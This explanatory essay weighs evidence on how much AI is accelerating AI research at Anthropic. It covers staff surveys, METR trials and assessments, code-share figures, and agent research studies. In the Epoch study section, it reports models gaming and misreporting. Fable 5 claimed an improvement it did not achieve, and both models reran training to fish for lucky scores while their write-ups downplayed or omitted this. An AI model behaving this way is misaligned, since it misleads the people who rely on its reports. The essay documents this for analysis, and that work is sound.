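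Staff still found Opus 4.5 very useful. The heavy users in the system card's survey estimated a median speed-up of 2x and a mean above 3x, according to a commentary quoted by the LessWrong user wunan, though the commentator suspected that these figures were inflated. When Anthropic surveyed 16 people about the next model, Opus 4.6, their estimates ranged from 1.3x to 8x and averaged about 2.5x, which is lower than the mean for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 was presumably no less useful, so the average probably depends a lot on who answers. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and the way Anthropic framed it.

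Anthropic has also run a test closer to research judgement, using 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whose choice was better. It preferred Opus 4.5's choice to the researcher's 51% of the time, and that of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, 64% of the time. But in a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, Anthropic reports that the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

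### What the code figures count

Cherny said that Claude wrote "pretty much all" of Cowork. As of May 2026, Anthropic could trace to Claude more than 80% of the lines merged into production across its whole codebase, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Its leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but those estimates include scripts and experimental code. The 80% may be slightly low, because Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's lines and other software generated some of the rest.

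The share of code written by AI doesn't show whether people are getting more done, so Anthropic also counts code per person. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain.

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what eight times as much code would mean for research. He assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI helps with nothing else. His simplest formula is:

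researcher speed-up = M^β

Here M is how many times more code people produce, and β is the fraction of their time that coding used to take. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the researcher speed-up is 2.83. Research also needs computing power, so overall R&D speeds up by less. Kwa cites a rough estimate by Ryan Greenblatt in which the overall R&D speed-up is the researcher speed-up raised to the power 0.55, if computing power stays the same. That gives an overall speed-up of 1.77.

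Kwa also gives the code figures for the two previous quarters, so the same formulas can produce estimates for the period around Cowork's release. The first two rows below are calculations from his figures, and the last row is his own.

| Period | Code per person, compared with before 2025 | Researcher speed-up | Overall R&D speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | 2.5x | 1.6x | 1.3x |
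| January to March 2026 | 5.8x | 2.4x | 1.6x |
| April to June 2026 | 8x | 2.8x | 1.8x |

On these assumptions, AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of perhaps 1.3 to 1.6 during the Cowork team's ten-day sprint. Amodei's own guess in February was lower, a gain of 15 to 20%.

Kwa's formula allows a larger speedup than the fixed-project arithmetic, under which someone who spends half her time coding could at most double her speed and her output of code. Anthropic's staff produced eight times as much code as before, and Kwa infers that they found uses for the extra.

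The inference is weaker if much of the extra code is padding. Developers in an earlier METR trial wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, and AI helps less with the most important code, Kwa's estimate for researchers falls to between 1.8x and 2.1x. People also build things they could easily do without, such as a diagram of every dependency in a project. Kwa settled on about 2.5x and noted that others at METR disagree.

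### Whether people can judge their own speed-up

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the safety research group Redwood Research called for a third party to run such surveys, and most wanted to hear from employees who understood exactly what the question meant.

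METR's 2025 trial is the best-known reason for caution. Experienced open-source developers listed real tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

The trial used tools from early 2025 and is weak evidence of how useful AI is now. In August 2025 METR began a follow-up with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the original developers' time by 18% and the new developers' time by 4%. Both confidence intervals include zero.

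METR considers even these estimates unreliable, and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to join the experiment. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting anything that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. The experiment therefore left out many of the tasks and people that AI helps most.

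People may also get faster at work that matters little, so in a later survey METR (2026) asked separately about speed and about value, meaning what a respondent's team or leadership would find valuable. According to Kwa, respondents put their gain at around 2x on average, but this figure is also self-reported.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that gave everyone the same task, so people couldn't choose their own. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, and METR randomly assigned each of them Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. Because the pilot compared two models, it can't show the gain over working without AI. The task also had a clear score, so the result may not apply to research that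 lacks one. But the pilot directly tested part of Amodei's argument, and found that a better model made people faster at one piece of AI research engineering.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The strongest evidence for a wider acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how fast the company's models were improving. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

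One analysis concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. The published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. That score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

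METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But METR thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to it in late 2025, just before Cowork. METR's assessment is therefore better evidence of a feedback loop in October 2026 than in January.

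It also suggests a much larger effect than Amodei's June estimate of 20 to 30%. If AI supplied 80% of the extra pace, it alone would have made progress about 70% faster. The gap is large enough to matter, even though neither figure is precise and the two describe different months and perhaps different quantities.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and state its main conclusions, and it said that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. This is still better support than the claim about Cowork has, because people from another organisation saw the internal data.

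If the estimate is right, individual researchers must have sped up by far more than 2x. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that progress also comes from more training compute, which AI had not sped up. To double the overall pace, researchers would have to find better algorithms perhaps two to three times as fast. If computing power for testing ideas matters as much as labour, the labour speed-up has to be the square of that, or about four to nine times. Cotra thinks the labour speed-up may now be about ten times, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

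Cotra also works at METR, though she didn't work on this assessment, and her figure is four times Kwa's. Kwa was writing in July and counted only the gain from coding agents. Even so, researchers at the same organisation can reach very different figures depending on what they assume about the work that isn't coding.

Anthropic's own statements about the acceleration changed during the autumn. Its safety policy sets a threshold that is met when the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the pace it had before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause. In its public risk report in August, the company described the gain from AI as significant but short of 2x. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2x and that METR calculated that one of the indicators implied 1.97x. METR's *Review of the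 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold.

In early November, Anthropic said in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the amended filing of 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The filing is therefore mainly a forecast, and METR's assessment remains the better evidence of what had already happened.

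### What agents do on their own

Two other studies tested AI working without human researchers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which a model had to invent a training method. Epoch chose a method that humans had recently invented and the models had never seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each a strong existing method to beat and 3,000 hours of GPU time, with no internet access.

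GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain. It would have scored 35% without an adjustment for how much its method slowed training, and it seems to have got there by copying techniques it already knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, though the model claimed one. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that some reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up omitted its own. A lab using such agents would need people to check their results.

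Two newer models did not fully solve the task, even though they had probably seen the human invention in their training data. GPT-6 Astra did best by rebuilding part of the method, while Fable 5.1 started on it but stopped after some bad results.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with a less defined task. The researchers took the central questions from two unpublished papers, one on the personas of language models and one on detecting when data in tables has changed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional GPU time to write a paper worthy of a leading conference. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

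The agents did all the engineering, including repairing crashing GPU machines and running hundreds of experiments. Humans helped only with logistics, such as credentials and a fault in the surrounding software. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

The agents' research judgement was much worse. The original authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but the agents tested those ideas on small or artificial data and dropped them too soon. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts, often for the same faults the human authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

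This is early evidence, because it comes from only two papers and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some of the study's leaders also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, so a fault in one model is a less likely explanation. The researchers could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research, which may also have lowered its score in Epoch's test.

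In an earlier experiment that is a useful comparison with Cowork, some of the same researchers gave the older Opus 4.6 a similar setup, and it built and shipped an iPhone app by itself. The research agents had a newer model and still failed, so an AI that can finish an app may be far from able to finish a research project.

Agents have done better at research when they had a score to improve. Anthropic gave a group of them an open safety problem, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

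### How the findings fit together

METR measured a company where researchers and AI work together, whereas the studies by Epoch and by Kirgis and colleagues measured AI working without researchers. A lab can speed up a great deal even if its agents fail when working alone, because its researchers can supply what the agents lack. At Anthropic, for example, a researcher can choose the question, let agents build and run twenty experiments, and notice on the second day that the dataset is too small. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had no researcher to catch such problems.

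METR's published estimate covers well-specified tasks, where an agent can try a change, read the score and try again. The results fit Hassabis's prediction at Davos that AI would automate checkable work first. They also support Amodei's expectation that AI would speed up the next generation of models before it could do all the work. The rejected papers and Epoch's 15% count against the idea that the loop can already run without people, but they don't refute Amodei's expectation.

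It is harder to say how much of a lab's progress depends on open-ended research. If most progress is incremental, as Anthropic argues, agents with poor judgement could keep speeding it up for years. If it depends on occasional new ideas, the acceleration should fade as labs use up the improvements that agents can find. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the coming year. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier AI development needs the skills their agents lacked.
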